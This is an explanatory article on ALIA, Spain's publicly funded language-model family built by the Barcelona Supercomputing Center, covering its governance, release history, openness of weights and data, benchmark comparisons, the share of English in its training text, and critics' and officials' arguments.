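# Criticism of ALIA, Spain's public language model, and the replies of its makers

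## What ALIA is, and what its defenders and critics argue

ALIA is Spain's public programme of artificial-intelligence models for text, speech and translation. The Spanish government pays for it out of national and European funds. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC), a public research centre, builds the models on MareNostrum 5, the European supercomputer it houses. Anyone, including companies, can download and use the models for free. The programme is meant to give Spain its own language technology and to make it work well in Spanish and the co-official languages: Catalan (called Valencian in Valencia), Basque and Galician. The first models came out on 20 January 2025, and the argument about them began the same day.

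### Who runs the programme

The Ministry for Digital Transformation and the Civil Service directs ALIA through its State Secretariat for Digitalisation and AI (SEDIA). According to *Case Study on ALIA* (2026) by OSOR, the European Commission's open-source observatory, SEDIA sets the policy and oversees the funding, while BSC coordinates the technical work and publishes the models. The Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA) checks that the models comply with the EU's AI Act. The case study draws on official documents and an interview with SEDIA, so its account is close to the programme's own.

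In its launch statement, *ALIA, Europe's first public, open and multilingual AI infrastructure* (2025), BSC traces ALIA to a 2019 Language Technologies Plan. According to the official gazette, BOE (2025), the national plan's main aim is to promote research and industry in language processing, machine translation and conversational systems, in Spanish and the co-official languages. ALIA also builds on two earlier projects, AINA, which the Catalan government promotes, and ILENIA, which SEDIA set up to connect the regions' efforts. Through ILENIA, research centres in Alicante, the Basque Country and Santiago de Compostela work with BSC.

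The phase that produced the current models ran to the end of June 2026, and OSOR found that SEDIA was still defining the next one. Praza Pública's *O Estado garante máis fondos "para seguir apoiando unha intelixencia artificial* (2026) reports that in April the state secretary assured Senén Barro, director of the Santiago centre, that the project would continue.

### What is in the family

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Developers count the training text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. A base model has only learned to continue text, so it may well answer a question with more questions. To make an instruction-tuned model, which is the kind a chatbot needs, developers train a base model further on example conversations so that it does what a user asks.

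ALIA-40B, with about 40 billion parameters, is the programme's largest text model, and newspapers often call it simply "ALIA". The programme also includes Salamandra, BSC's family of smaller models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, which run on much cheaper hardware. SalamandraTA translates, and Salamandra-Guard helps to keep public-service applications safe. Another group of models, built on an older design called RoBERTa, analyses and classifies text. At the launch, users could reach five general text models through a website called the ALIA Kit, according to *First AI language models available in the four official languages* (2025), published on the government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es. Only two of the five were instruction-tuned. The Kit also offered nine translation models, speech data that included more than 270 hours of Valencian parliament sessions, and CATalog, a corpus of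 17.45 billion words.

The shared name causes mix-ups. In Silicon's *This is ALIA, the AI promoted by the Spanish Government*, Luis de la Fuente, a researcher at the International University of La Rioja who supports the project, said that ALIA had learned from some 17 billion words in 34 million documents. Those figures describe CATalog, a Catalan corpus, and ALIA-40B had by then processed about 300 times as much text.

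### What is open, and what is not

BSC publishes the trained parameters (the "weights") of ALIA-40B, together with its training scripts and configuration files, under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, including commercially. The training data, however, come from dozens of sources under different terms: public-domain web crawls, Wikipedia and its sister sites, EU law, program code under whatever licence its writers chose, and collections that BSC obtained by agreement. BSC lists these sources in the *ALIA-40b Model Card*, the technical description that accompanies the model, and states there that it will not release the assembled dataset to third parties.

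That partly conflicts with what some officials and supporters have told the public. datos.gob.es told readers that they could download the datasets used, and the practitioner who blogs as nataliaelv called the models fully open, data included. Both are partly right, since many of the sources are public collections and CATalog can be downloaded. But CATalog's roughly 23 billion tokens are less than one per cent of the 2.68 trillion in the later training corpus, and someone who wanted to rebuild ALIA-40B would have to gather most of the text again. BSC has been more open with the later stages and has published the conversations and preference data behind the June 2026 version, as it notes in the model card for *ALIA-40b-instruct-2606*.

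### Releases and token counts

BSC numbers its recent versions by year and month, so that 2605 stands for May 2026. The main dates are these:

- 25 February 2024: Pedro Sánchez, the prime minister, announced an open model trained in Spanish and the co-official languages at a dinner of the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona. Science Media Centre Spain's *Reactions* (2024) collected experts' first responses the next morning.
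- 20 January 2025: Sánchez announced the release of the first models, including ALIA-40B as a base model.
- 17 December 2025: the ministry released an instruction-tuned ALIA-40B, which it presented in *The Government gives new impetus to ALIA* (2025).
- January 2026: BSC posted version 2601 of the instruction-tuned model.
- May 2026: version 2605 followed, with better formatting and closer adherence to users' constraints. BSC's card for that version still carried the label "work in progress".
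- June 2026: version 2606 brought further safety training and steadier behaviour in long conversations.
- July 2026: BSC updated a separate variant that can call outside software tools.

Even the base model changed after its release. At launch, ALIA-40B had trained for more than eight months on 6.9 trillion tokens, and BSC planned to continue to 9.2 trillion. The later model card lists 9.37 trillion, over a third more. Some English coverage gives the launch figure as 6.9 billion, a mistranslation of the Spanish *billón*, which means a trillion.

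That total counts repeated readings of the same text. BSC describes 1.6 passes over a corpus of 2.4 trillion tokens and two passes over a revised corpus of 2.68 trillion. It then added 160 billion tokens of higher-quality text and a small amount of text to lengthen the passages the model can handle, for a total of about 9.37 trillion. For the 2026 versions, BSC trained the model on more text, which brought the total to 9.83 trillion.

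Critics therefore judged different models depending on when they wrote. A complaint from January 2025 is about an unfinished base model and the smaller chat models around it, and may not apply to the assistant that BSC published in June 2026.

### The case for ALIA

María González Veracruz, the state secretary who heads SEDIA, summed up the government's aims as ["strengthening our sovereignty and boosting our talent"]() when she presented the instruction-tuned model.

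María González Veracruz described ALIA as an ongoing project that keeps publishing improvements, and said other countries were now following Spain's lead. Two months earlier in Andorra, she had argued that a country cannot have technological sovereignty without linguistic sovereignty, according to the ministry's *María González Veracruz defiende en Andorra "una posición unida de Europa* (2025). Mateo Valero, BSC's director, said at the launch that no other AI system reflects Spain's languages and culture so well. The government also presents ALIA as a public good. According to datos.gob.es, small firms cannot afford to train a model from scratch but can adapt one that the state has already paid for, and open documentation makes it easier to see where a model fails.

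Several people outside government agree. Pablo Méndez, who directs AI at the consultancy Altia, told Silicon that every state should have models trained on large bodies of text in its citizens' languages. Juan Ignacio Moreno of the technology firm Innova-tsn worried about sensitive data leaving the European Union when Spanish institutions rely on foreign models. He granted that American and Chinese models already handle Spanish very accurately, but expected local documents to make ALIA fit Spanish needs better. Nuria Oliver of the research institute ELLIS Alicante welcomed the plan in 2024, arguing that models trained mostly on English can carry English habits into other languages. She disclosed that her institute was collaborating on the state's language-model work.

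### The case against

The first complaints were that ALIA was late and unfinished. On launch day the journalist José A. González (2025), in *The Government Unveils ALIA, Its AI That Warns 'It Is Not Safe'*, described a tool that had arrived months late, displayed a security warning and could not yet answer certain queries. Marc Bara, a professor at OBS Business School, told Silicon that ALIA-40B scored below Llama 2, an open model that the American company Meta had released in July 2023, and that a model meant to promote Spanish had learned from far more English. He welcomed its open licence but said that Llama 2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek were open too, so Spain had paid to build something that others already gave away. He also thought the announced pilot projects, a chatbot for the Tax Agency and a tool for diagnosing heart failure earlier, did not justify the investment. The paper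 *LLM performance on mathematical reasoning in Catalan language* tested models on school competition problems in Catalan and found that ALIA did worse than all the others.

### Invest, but differently

Bara takes a middle position. He thinks the state should have adapted existing models to the needs of the Spanish administration, trained local talent, and spent money on the basic digital infrastructure of public offices, where he thinks citizens would notice the difference at once. Developers can adapt a model this way by continuing its training on Spanish text or by tuning it on examples of a particular task. Both methods cost far less than training a model from scratch.

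When Sánchez announced the project, Andreas Kaltenbrunner of the Open University of Catalonia told Science Media Centre Spain that he supported it, especially for the co-official languages, but wondered whether a model confined to a few languages would lose the benefits of learning many together. BSC later trained on 35 languages. Teodoro Calonge of the University of Valladolid, who also supported the project, said leading developers thought the computing required was too much for any single centre. Europe has since started OpenEuroLLM, in which 20 institutions, companies and research centres are developing open models together, according to Alvy's *Modelos de lenguaje abiertos para una IA más transparente en Europa* (2025). Instituto Cervantes' *Más de 19.000 modelos abiertos de inteligencia artificial están etiquetados en español* (2026) points to coordination between Spain and Spanish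 America. BSC already leads an EU-funded network with Latin America for AI in Spanish and Portuguese, according to ABC Color's *UE y Latinoamérica conectan sus recursos de supercomputación para impulsar la IA* (2026).

The blogger nataliaelv makes a more practical version of this criticism, having left BSC's public forum on ALIA in favour of public AI but unsure of its prospects. The blogger gathered that most companies did not yet see the models as a real alternative to the big American providers. Public supercomputers help firms train models, but to serve customers a firm must then run its model day and night, and the costs and technical difficulties grow at that stage. BSC was working on a service for this but gave few details.

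Bara calls the intention behind ALIA laudable, so the two sides are closer on aims than the tone of the debate suggests. They disagree about whether the government released the models too soon, how the models compare in quality with open rivals, the training data and the role of English in it, the cost, and whether Spain should have trained a model from scratch at all.

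## The January 2025 launch and the state of the released models

Sánchez announced the models at HispanIA 2040, a government event that five other ministers attended, and said the first of them had gone online minutes earlier. That same afternoon, González published his complaints about the delay, the security warning and the unanswered queries. His headline was about the tool's failure to recognise Sánchez.

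### The delay and the demonstration

According to González, the government first planned to release ALIA after the summer of 2024, and the delay was several months, "nearly a year". ALIA was about four months late relative to the planned date. The delay is close to a year only if counted from Sánchez's first announcement in February 2024.

BSC gave no reason for the delay in its launch statement, but its training figures suggest one. By 20 January it had trained ALIA-40B for more than eight months, so it must have begun by about May 2024. The model had processed three quarters of the planned 9.2 trillion tokens, and the rest would have taken almost three more months. At an even pace, it would have processed only about half that amount by the end of September. The complaint that the government missed its own date is fair, but releasing the model on time would have given critics much stronger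 grounds for their other complaint, that ALIA was unfinished.

Visitors to the website saw a warning not to enter confidential information because someone could steal it, and González traced this to a missing HTTPS certificate. HTTPS encrypts what passes between a browser and a website, and without it other people on the same network may be able to read what a visitor types. González attributed the warning to the tool, but it probably came from the browser, since it closely resembles the notice that Google's Chrome shows on any unencrypted page. The problem was in the website and did not affect the model. A certificate costs little or nothing and takes minutes to install, so the lapse was minor but hard to excuse at a launch led by a prime minister.

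González did not name the model that gave the bad answers, and neither did BSC in its launch statement. The best guess is a Salamandra model with 7 billion parameters. Only two of the five general text models that datos.gob.es counted at the launch were instruction-tuned, and ALIA-40B had no tuned version until December, so both must have been Salamandra models. When the ministry presented the tuned ALIA-40B in *The Government gives new impetus to ALIA by making model 40B Instructed* (2025), it gave the previous version's size as 7 billion parameters. BSC's public chat page for testing models was running *salamandra-7b-instruct-tools* in October 2025 and the December version of ALIA-40B by January 2026.

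None of this proves which model ran on launch day. It could have been the unfinished ALIA-40B connected to a chat window, in which case bad answers were to be expected. If it was a Salamandra, the press was testing a model less than a fifth the size of the one Sánchez announced, and its mistakes are weak evidence about ALIA-40B.

### Why a base model makes a poor chatbot

ALIA-40B is a base model, which only continues text, so BSC's sample prompts for it are unfinished sentences. One is "The future of AI is", and another, in Catalan, stops just before naming the highest point of the Montseny Natural Park.

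Suppose someone types "Who is Pedro Sánchez?" instead. On the web, that sentence might appear in a list of quiz questions, at the top of a newspaper profile or at the start of a forum argument. The model could reasonably continue it with more quiz questions, which wouldn't answer the user. It may have learned the answer in training and still not give it, whereas the prompt "Pedro Sánchez is the prime minister of" would probably produce the right word.

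The ALIA-40B model released at launch lacked two stages of training that BSC carried out for the June 2026 version. BSC first trained the model on about 714,000 example conversations, in which special markers show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The second stage, called alignment, used some 70,000 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answer the same prompt, and training makes the higher-rated one more likely. Most of the pairs were meant to make the model more helpful, about a quarter dealt with safety, and the rest taught it to follow exact instructions.

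ALIA-40B had been through neither instruction tuning nor alignment in January 2025. BSC warns on the base model's card that it "has not undergone instruction tuning or alignment with human preferences" and strongly recommends further training before deployment. The current card describes the fully trained model, so BSC must have revised it since the launch, and people who read it then may not have seen the same warning.

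### The comparison with ChatGPT

Journalists had been comparing ALIA with ChatGPT since before it existed. In February 2024 El Cronista headlined its report on Sánchez's first announcement with a goodbye to ChatGPT, although Sánchez had promised a foundation model, a general model on which others build applications. On launch day González likened ALIA to ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. Luis de la Fuente, the La Rioja researcher and a supporter of ALIA, told Silicon that it was the equivalent of ChatGPT, only free to use.

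Officials worded their claims more carefully. BSC called ALIA-40B a foundational model, and neither BSC's launch statement nor datos.gob.es's article a week later mentions ChatGPT. datos.gob.es named developers and small and medium-sized firms among the main beneficiaries, and recommended specialised models to readers with specific needs. In *ALIA is a pioneering initiative in the European Union*, AESIA described the models as a way to promote research and develop technology in Spanish.

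But the same officials also offered ALIA to the public. AESIA announced that the models were available "for all users", BSC promised to democratise access to AI for citizens, and González reported that the government was offering the chatbot to citizens as well as to companies and public offices. Few citizens can use a file of 40 billion numbers, so they judged ALIA by the chat window, which they could try. *ALIA and foundational models* (2025), which datos.gob.es published in April, gave a fuller explanation and described foundation models as systems that developers can adapt to many tasks, but the public had formed its first impression three months earlier. The press made the comparison, but the government did too little to prevent it.

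### DeepSeek's release on the same day

The timing of ALIA's launch was also unlucky. On the same day, 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model trained to reason through problems. Enrique Dans, a Spanish technology columnist, confirms the date in *El avance de la inteligencia artificial y sus complejas implicaciones* (2025). Nine days after the release, he wrote that a small, little-known company had become the sole focus of the debate about AI, with a model that seemed to surpass the best Western ones.

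The two experts who mentioned DeepSeek in Silicon drew opposite conclusions from it. Pablo Beldarrain of the consultancy Neoris saw the cheap, capable Chinese model as proof that other regions were investing in AI for their own languages and needs, and as a reason for Europe to do the same. Marc Bara saw it as one more open model that Spain could have used. Neither mentioned that DeepSeek's model and ALIA were released on the same day.

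The coincidence made ALIA look worse, because anyone could compare its unfinished base model with a finished reasoning model. That comparison is weak evidence about the quality of BSC's work, since the two releases were different kinds of product. The coincidence does support Bara's narrower point that an open licence no longer set ALIA apart.

BSC later made heavy use of another DeepSeek model, DeepSeek-V3. Going by the breakdown on BSC's model card, DeepSeek-V3 wrote, translated or extended roughly three quarters of the conversations used to train the June 2026 version of ALIA-40B. It also rated the replies BSC used for alignment.

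### Eleven months to a chatbot, and then an uneven repair

The instruction-tuned ALIA-40B came out on 17 December 2025. A shortage of computing power hardly explains the wait, since BSC used up to 2,048 graphics processors to train the base model but only 32 to train the June 2026 version on example conversations and 48 to align it. Preparing good examples in Spanish, Catalan, Basque, Galician and English may well have taken longer than the training.

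The ministry and BSC described the December model differently. The ministry said developers had aligned and instruction-tuned it with data suited to Spanish society and culture, drawing on human translators and supervised machine-generated text. BSC called the alignment preliminary and warned that the model had not been through a full safety procedure, could produce false or harmful content, and needed extra filters before use in a real service.

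Progress after that was uneven. In January 2026 BSC reported that the model followed instructions more reliably and handled messy input better. The May version wrote better summaries, followed the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot more closely, and could take in about five times as much text at once as the base model. BSC also noted that this version, unlike its predecessors, had not gone through alignment, a layer of safety training.

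BSC restored that layer in June. It cut the set of preference pairs by more than 80 per cent and judged the smaller set much higher in quality. Its annotators then tested the model with hostile prompts in five languages, and on average 4.5 per cent of the attacks succeeded. That is respectable for a research model, but BSC's own staff wrote the attacks and DeepSeek-V3 judged the answers, so outsiders might find more weaknesses. Human evaluators scored the model 86 out of 100 for following instructions, but the test had only 20 items.

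Unlike the January 2025 base model, the June model is a working assistant. BSC still describes its alignment as preliminary. It offers the model "as-is", as part of an experimental scientific project, with no guarantee that it suits commercial or production use. Such disclaimers are common in open software, but BSC also tells developers not to use the model in critical applications without extensive testing.

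### The public challenges

The ministry also asked the public to help, holding the first ALIA Challenge on the day it released the tuned model. More than 30 of the 91 people registered took part. They competed to get valid answers from ALIA with as little computation as possible, so the exercise was more about saving energy than correcting the model.

The second challenge dealt with the model's behaviour. The ministry gave the results in *More than 1,000 people collaborate in the challenge to align ALIA* (2026). In the online phase, 974 people from 48 Spanish provinces and 18 countries chose a topic, such as hate, crime, defamation, gender bias or medical advice, and tried to get a bad answer from the tuned ALIA-40B. They approved its reply or wrote a better one. They made 29,404 attempts and proposed 1,780 replies. In Barcelona in March, 85 participants then checked the data and used it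 to build an automatic "judge" that rates answers by human preferences. Amazon's cloud division and the Spanish firm Multiverse Computing supported the project.

These numbers measure participation, and the ministry did not report how many of the attempts succeeded. The ratio of one proposed reply to every 16 or 17 attempts is not a failure rate, since some participants may have spotted an error without correcting it.

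It is also unclear whether the challenge improved the model. The ministry designed it to produce tangible improvements in ALIA-40B, but the May version was not aligned, and BSC does not list the challenge among the data sources for the June version. BSC did start from prompts by human annotators when it generated the June safety data, and it may have used the public's contributions for testing or kept them for a later release. The challenge was good public outreach, but without a before-and-after comparison, nobody has yet shown that it had a technical benefit.

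### "A continuous process"

María González Veracruz gave the government's broadest reply when she presented the tuned model in December 2025, calling ALIA "an open project, a continuous process". She did not address the launch-day complaints one by one, but her argument does answer the charge that ALIA was unfinished, because BSC had said from the start that training would continue and it did turn the base model into an assistant. Publishing early also let researchers start working with the model months sooner.

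Her reply does not explain the missed date or the insecure website, because an ongoing project can still meet its deadlines and secure its site. It also leaves open when ALIA will be ready for the government's intended uses. In March 2026 González Veracruz called ALIA safe and unbiased and said that companies and public offices were already using it. Three months later BSC still warned that the model might contain biases and said that it was still evaluating them. Much as in January 2025, officials were promising more than the developers would vouch for.

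The improvements have not won over every critic. Javier Pastor, senior editor at the technology site Xataka, wrote in *España tiene un plan casi perfecto para convertirse en una potencia de IA* (2026) that ALIA still gave cause for doubt. His article, about the government's new national AI plan, appeared three months after BSC released the June version. In September 2026, he also linked to a Xataka article whose headline called ALIA's start erratic and disappointing.

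## How ALIA compares with open models, and how much of its training data is English

The most specific complaint about ALIA-40B's quality is Marc Bara's claim that it scored below Llama 2. BSC left Llama 2 out of its main comparison and used newer models instead. In that comparison, BSC's models often beat the others in Basque and do well in Catalan, but are much less impressive in Spanish.

### BSC's own results

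*Salamandra Technical Report* (Gonzalez-Agirre, Pàmies, Llop and colleagues, 2025), BSC's main account of its models, claims "competitive performance when compared to similarly sized open-source models". BSC tested base models on dozens of tasks, showing each model five solved examples before every question. It compared Salamandra 7B with models of 6 to 9 billion parameters, including Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma-2 9B and a 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. It did not test Qwen, the open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. It tested an unfinished version of ALIA-40B, but no rival of that size.

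Some of their scores, as percentages of correct answers:

| Task | Language | Salamandra 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma-2 9B | ALIA-40B (unfinished) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing a story's ending | Spanish | 74.3 | 73.7 | 71.1 | 76.9 | 78.9 |
| Choosing a story's ending | Catalan | 75.5 | 72.5 | 70.3 | 75.5 | 78.1 |
| Choosing a story's ending | Basque | 66.1 | 56.9 | 50.6 | 62.4 | 70.8 |
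| Reading comprehension | Spanish | 51.6 | 82.0 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 74.9 |
| Reading comprehension | Catalan | 53.8 | 80.7 | 75.6 | 86.9 | 78.4 |
| Reading comprehension | Galician | 52.9 | 80.9 | 68.1 | 86.3 | 75.7 |
| Reading comprehension | Basque | 46.8 | 61.6 | 36.1 | 80.8 | 70.3 |
| School mathematics | Spanish | 6 | 12 | 9 | 27 | 12 |
| Trivia | Basque | 52.4 | 44.0 | 34.5 | 52.3 | 63.6 |

Random guessing would score about 50 per cent on the story endings and 25 per cent on reading comprehension.

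Salamandra 7B's results support BSC's claim in Basque. The model beat Llama 3.1 8B on eight of the 13 Basque tasks and tied on one. In Spanish, excluding a grammar test, it beat Llama on only five of 12 tasks and trailed it by 30 points in reading comprehension. Gemma-2 9B did even better than Llama in Spanish. BSC notes that Google trained the Gemma-2 models partly to imitate larger ones, which may explain some of their lead.

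The results for ALIA-40B are harder to defend. It has more than four times as many parameters as Gemma-2 9B, but it lost on six of the ten Spanish tasks for which BSC published both models' scores, again leaving aside grammar. It won on eight of 11 tasks in Basque. These scores are from before the final phase of training, on higher-quality text, so the finished model probably scores higher. BSC compared ALIA-40B only with much smaller models, so the claim that BSC's models compete with open models of similar size is untested for this one.

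On BSC's Spanish tests, ALIA-40B often performed like a smaller model. This also weakens OSOR's claim, in the European Commission's case study, that the large amount of training text gives ALIA-40B the quality of "a much larger system".

At the launch, BSC called ALIA-40B Europe's most advanced public multilingual foundational model. Its nearest European rival in BSC's tests was EuroLLM 9B. The unfinished ALIA-40B scored 70 per cent in Basque reading comprehension, against EuroLLM's 37. In Spanish it scored 75 against 74, and EuroLLM was ahead on another Spanish question-answering test. BSC's claim is defensible, but ALIA-40B's lead in Spanish reading comprehension was small for a model more than four times the size of EuroLLM.

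Instruction tuning had mixed effects on the smaller models' scores. Salamandra 7B's score in Spanish reading comprehension rose from 52 to 69 per cent, still well behind the tuned versions of Llama (88) and Gemma (90). Its translation got worse. For Catalan, its score on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human one, fell from 30.6 to 20.5. BSC called the general drop in translation "particularly worrying", because the base model had been among the leaders.

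SalamandraTA, the translation model, is the programme's strongest result against open competitors. *From SALAMANDRA to SALAMANDRATA* (Garcia Gilabert, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compares it with three open translation systems. When all the systems generated text the same way, the 7-billion-parameter model beat the best of the three in five of six directions, including English to Czech and English to Estonian, and narrowly lost in the sixth, Czech to German. BSC's team raised the scores further by generating several translations and choosing among them with COMET, an automatic measure of quality. Because they also reported the results in COMET, those higher scores somewhat overstate the model's quality.

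### What outsiders found

Independent benchmarks have mostly tested the smaller Salamandra models. *La Leaderboard* (2025) ranks 50 open models on tasks in the languages of Spain and Latin America. The tuned Salamandra 7B trailed the tuned Gemma-2 9B most in Spanish, where it averaged 51.4 to Gemma's 61.7, and least in Catalan (53.2 to 57.3). It also trailed in Basque (46.2 to 54.1) and Galician (41.7 to 46.5). Still, Salamandra finished among the top ten models on 25 tasks.

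It did worse in Portuguese, which BSC included in training but did not prioritise. In *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026), which presents Portugal's own language model, Salamandra 7B scored 34.1 on open exam questions, the lowest of the 14 models tested. Llama 3.1 8B scored 53.8 and the newer Qwen 3-8B scored 77.3. But Salamandra scored 42.7 on P3B3, another of the paper's tests, well above Llama's 27.8 and Qwen's 18.9. How Salamandra compares with these models in Portuguese therefore depends on the test, which a single average would not show.

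ALIA-40B can be roughly compared with larger models in Basque, because *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) gives results on several of the tests that BSC used. The unfinished ALIA-40B scored 54 per cent on Basque language proficiency, against 44 for a general 70-billion-parameter chat model in that paper. The two were almost level on trivia (64 to 63), but ALIA-40B was behind on public-service exams (55 to 63) and far behind on reading comprehension (70 to 89). GPT-4o, a commercial model that OpenAI released in 2024, beat both on all four tests. The two teams may have run the tests differently, so small gaps mean little, but ALIA-40B's lead in proficiency is large enough to suggest that BSC's extra effort on Basque helped.

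Even OSOR conceded in June 2026 that ALIA's general capabilities "do not yet match those of the largest commercial frontier models", and it recommended explaining more clearly which uses ALIA suits. The latest general chat version of ALIA-40B came out that same month. How ALIA-40B compares with current open models of similar size is less clear, because nearly all published comparisons use Salamandra 7B or the unfinished base model.

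### Worse than guessing in mathematics

Researchers in Valencia gave ALIA, DeepSeek and other models high-school problems from the Kangaroo mathematics competition, written in Catalan, with five possible answers each. *LLM performance on mathematical reasoning in Catalan language* reports that ALIA did worse than random guessing, which would score about 20 per cent, while models like DeepSeek reached up to 96 per cent.

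In their abstract, the researchers call the model simply "ALIA". The paper was online by the end of March 2025, more than eight months before the ministry released a tuned ALIA-40B, so they must have tested either the base model or one of the small Salamandra chat models.

One likely reason ALIA scored below chance is that it did not always choose an answer. Guessing on every problem would get about a fifth of them right, since each has five options. But the researchers found that ALIA frequently failed to give complete reasoning. If it broke off before choosing an answer on a quarter of the problems and guessed on the rest, it would score 15 per cent. Answers that the researchers could not match to one of the five options would also lower the score.

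Favouring certain options could also have lowered the model's score. Júlia Falcão, a BSC engineer, said in a talk that when a prompt lists several answers, models tend to pick the first (Falcão (2025), in *Training an LLM from scratch*). A model that always chose A would get only the problems whose answer is A right. To avoid this, BSC leaves the options out of the prompt and measures the probability the model assigns to each one. Chance also affects scores on a short test. On 30 questions, someone guessing at random would get five or fewer right more than 40 per cent of the time, although the expected score is six.

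BSC's own tests show how much a test's format can matter. In Galician, Gemma-2 9B solved 23 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems as a base model but only 2 per cent after instruction tuning. The test required an exact final answer straight after five examples. That format suits base models, which continue text, better than models trained to chat. When BSC instead asked the tuned models to explain their reasoning in Spanish and had another language model mark the answers, Gemma got 98 per cent right.

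Format doesn't fully explain the result, though. In that more forgiving Spanish test, Salamandra 7B got only 63 per cent, against 97 for Llama 3.1 8B and 92 for Mistral. The unfinished ALIA-40B solved about 11 or 12 per cent of the problems in the stricter test, which BSC blamed on a lack of specialised mathematical training. The Valencia result is therefore good evidence that the ALIA model available in early 2025 was a poor mathematics assistant, but weak evidence about how well it could reason. It does not cover the versions BSC released in 2026.

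### How much English ALIA learned from

The critics are right that a model meant to promote Spanish was trained mostly on other languages. English made up 39.31 per cent of the corpus with which BSC began training, and Spanish 16.12 per cent. Catalan made up 1.97 per cent, Galician 0.31 and Basque 0.24, so Spain's languages together accounted for less than a fifth. The rest was program code and other European languages, the largest of which was French at 6.6 per cent.

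These shares already reflect the extra weight BSC gave the languages of Spain. It used each text in Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque twice and only half of the program code. BSC has given conflicting accounts of whether it also used only half of the English. It says in the model card that it did. *Salamandra Technical Report* says the same in its text, but the table beside that text lists one full pass over the English and half a pass over the code, and the report's description of the dataset mentions halving only the code.

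The difference affects estimates of what the original collection contained. For every 100 units of the adjusted corpus, undoing the doubling reduces Spanish from 16.12 units to 8.06 and also halves Catalan, Galician and Basque, while undoing the halving raises code from 5.78 units to 11.56. That leaves about 96.5 units, of which 41 per cent are English and 8 per cent Spanish. If BSC had also halved the English, the original collection would have contained 78.62 units of English instead of 39.31, making it about 58 per cent English and 6 per cent Spanish.

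The figure of 41 per cent is more likely, because the table gives a separate number for every language, but BSC's conflicting statements leave some doubt. The discrepancy doesn't affect the critics' main point, since the model was trained on the same mix either way. It is unclear, though, how far BSC went to reduce the share of English.

After 1.6 passes through the training data, BSC added FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages in English, which made up 10.24 per cent of the revised corpus. BSC says this replaced Colossal OSCAR, a multilingual collection of web pages, yet still lists Colossal OSCAR as 53 per cent of the text. FineWeb-Edu probably replaced only the English part, in which case the share of English may have changed little.

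English was more prominent at the end of training. For the smaller Salamandra models, BSC added a final phase of 315 billion tokens, of which 55.5 per cent came from the English dataset FineWeb-Edu alone. Even if all 160 billion tokens of ALIA-40B's final phase had been in English, they would have raised the English share of its training data by only about one percentage point. But developers save their best text for this phase because it can have a large effect for its size, so the overall share may understate the influence of English.

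The example conversations used to train the first Salamandra chat models were even more skewed towards English, which made up 67 per cent of them. Spanish made up 15 per cent, Catalan 13 per cent, and Basque and Galician less than one per cent each. BSC acknowledged the imbalance and said that more examples in other languages could substantially improve the models.

By international standards, though, ALIA's training data contains little English. About 90 per cent of the training text of popular language models is English, according to OSOR, and BSC describes most competing open models as trained primarily on English. Some critics would rather Spain had used one of those open models. ALIA's training text is not mainly Spanish, but the share of Spanish in those models' training text is even smaller.

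### Why BSC did not simply use more Spanish

BSC's main answer is that there isn't enough text. The shortage is clearest in Basque. BSC had about 2.5 billion words of it before doubling, and used 939 billion words of English. Spanish has much more text than Basque but still far less than English. Amigó, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues measured an 83 per cent gap between English and Spanish in the text available online, in *Proyecto Espacio de Observación de Inteligencia Artificial en Español*. Their project, ODESIA, is run by Spain's distance university, UNED, with public funding.

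The four languages of Spain supplied about 220 billion tokens before doubling, and BSC trained ALIA-40B on 9.37 trillion. Training on the same amount of text in those languages alone would have meant using every text roughly 40 times. With the doubling and repeated passes, BSC already used them about seven times. Repetition helps less and less, so BSC could not simply have dropped the English and kept the same amount of training. It could have trained for less time or given Spanish a somewhat larger share. Falcão said the aim was to include enough English for the model to learn many tasks and subjects, but not so much that it learns the smaller languages less well.

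BSC did give every language equal weight when it built the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, before training the model. A tokenizer built from little Basque text breaks Basque words into many small pieces, which makes them slower to process and leaves less room for the rest of a text. BSC used roughly 93 million words of each language. As a result, Basque needed far fewer pieces, and English only slightly more.

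### Whether English helps or harms the smaller languages

BSC also relies on transfer between languages. A multilingual model uses the same parameters for all its languages, so something it learns in English, such as how to summarise an argument, may also help it in Basque. But those parameters have limited capacity, and training on too many languages can make a model worse at each. In the research BSC cites, moderate amounts of text in other languages tend to help languages with little text of their own and to harm those with plenty, though some researchers have found harm to both.

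ALIA's results fit the idea that this arrangement makes the model better at Basque and worse at Spanish. They don't prove it, because BSC also doubled the Basque text and gathered more of it with local organisations, which alone could explain the good Basque scores. To isolate the effect of English, BSC would have to train two models that differ only in how much English text they are trained on.

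In the clearest experiment, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues taught SalamandraTA to translate from English into Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, and included translations into Hindi, a close relative. Without the Hindi, the model's BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, fell from 9.32 to 0.35. When BSC tuned Salamandra for conversation, adding examples in related Iberian languages also improved the results in Spanish, Catalan and English, but adding examples in all the languages of the training corpus made them worse.

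This supports using Portuguese to help Galician much more strongly than it supports using English to help Basque, which has no known living relatives. But a model can also mix up closely related languages. Falcão showed one answering a question asked in Catalan with a sentence in Galician or Portuguese.

Relying on English may also do harm. The SalamandraTA team started from versions of the models that had not been through the final phase, in which English dominated, because they thought that phase's narrower selection of text might make translation worse. They also paired texts through Spanish and Catalan as well as English, because earlier research had found that relying on English alone biases a model's internal workings towards English.

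Training ALIA on less English might not have improved its Spanish. Amigó and colleagues found that language models built for Spanish did no better in Spanish than equivalent multilingual ones. Their study ended in March 2024, before ALIA, and mostly involved classifying and labelling text, so it is only indirect evidence about chatbots. The researchers also tested six chatbot-style models on university entrance questions. The open models did 12 per cent worse in Spanish than in English, while the commercial ones did slightly better in Spanish, perhaps because their training data included the original Spanish questions.

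By June 2025, BSC had made an "Iberian Salamandra" by continuing to train an existing model on Iberian languages only. Comparing it with the original in Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque could help show whether more training on those languages improves the model, and what it loses as a result.

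## What ALIA cost, and whether a country should train its own model

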